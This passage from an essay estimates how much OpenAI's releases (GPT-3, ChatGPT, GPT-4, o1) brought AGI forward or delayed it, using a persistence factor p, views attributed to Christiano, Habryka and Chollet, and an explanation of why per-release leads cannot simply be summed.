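| Advance at the earlier milestone | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 1/3 | *p* = 0.85 | *p* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 against expectations: 11 months | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
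| First model of GPT-3's standard anywhere: 20 months | 2 | 7 | 17 | 26 |
| First popular chatbot, from Cottier's and Pichai's figures: 29 months | 3 | 10 | 25 | 38 |
| ChatGPT-like abilities, from the LessWrong commenter: 36–84 months | 4–8 | 12–28 | 31–71 | 47–109 |

Christiano's estimate of a few weeks is compatible with a much larger effect for the whole company. If the *p* implied by his answer also applied to the 29-month advance, AGI would come two to eight months earlier. If it applied to the commenter's three to seven years, AGI would come between two months and almost two years earlier. Christiano did not make this calculation, and the effect of an idea such as scaling may persist better than that of a burst of publicity. But his 2022 comment that OpenAI had sped up AI meaningfully suggests that he would put the company's whole effect at more than a few weeks.

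People who think OpenAI sped up AI still disagree about how long the world would have waited for another organisation to bet on a model like GPT-3, and about the value of *p*. Their views on the two tend to go together. Someone who, like Christiano, puts more weight on fundamentals will expect a short wait and a fading lead (a small *p*), while someone who, like Habryka, sees events as more contingent will expect a long wait and a lasting effect (a large *p*). Each multiplies the resulting advance by *p*, so their answers differ by more than their views on either point.

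Chollet's claim that OpenAI delayed AGI conflicts with the other claims under any of these definitions. If OpenAI brought popular chatbots forward by 29 months and thereby delayed AGI by five to ten years, *p* would be between −2 and −4, meaning that each month gained on chatbots delayed AGI by two to four months.

### Why the advances do not add up

GPT-3 was trained 14 months before the first model to equal it, GPT-4 was released about 12 months before its first equal, and OpenAI's first reasoning models were at least four months ahead. These leads can't be added to give a total of 30 months, because part of GPT-4's lead may be what was left of GPT-3's.

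Adding up the effects of separate releases can also count an effect twice, because later products depended on earlier ones. Habryka guessed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT would not have come out when it did without GPT-3, so some of the investment that followed ChatGPT is also an effect of GPT-3. The same applies to o1, which OpenAI could not have released in September 2024 without years of earlier work on language models.

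The 29-month figure for the first popular chatbot avoids this problem because it adds Pichai's nine months to the 20 for GPT-3. But both numbers estimate how much earlier language models and chatbots arrived. To convert them into an advance for AGI, we would need a separate *p* for each, because some of the gain from GPT-3 may have faded before ChatGPT appeared.

Adding the delays from separate releases can also make the total too small. Removing only ChatGPT delays the public's discovery of language models by at most 15 weeks, and removing only GPT-4 does not delay it at all, so the sum is at most 15 weeks. But if OpenAI had released neither, the public might have waited nine months for Google's chatbot, by Pichai's longer estimate. Either product could have introduced the public to language models without the other, so removing them one at a time leaves out most of their joint effect.
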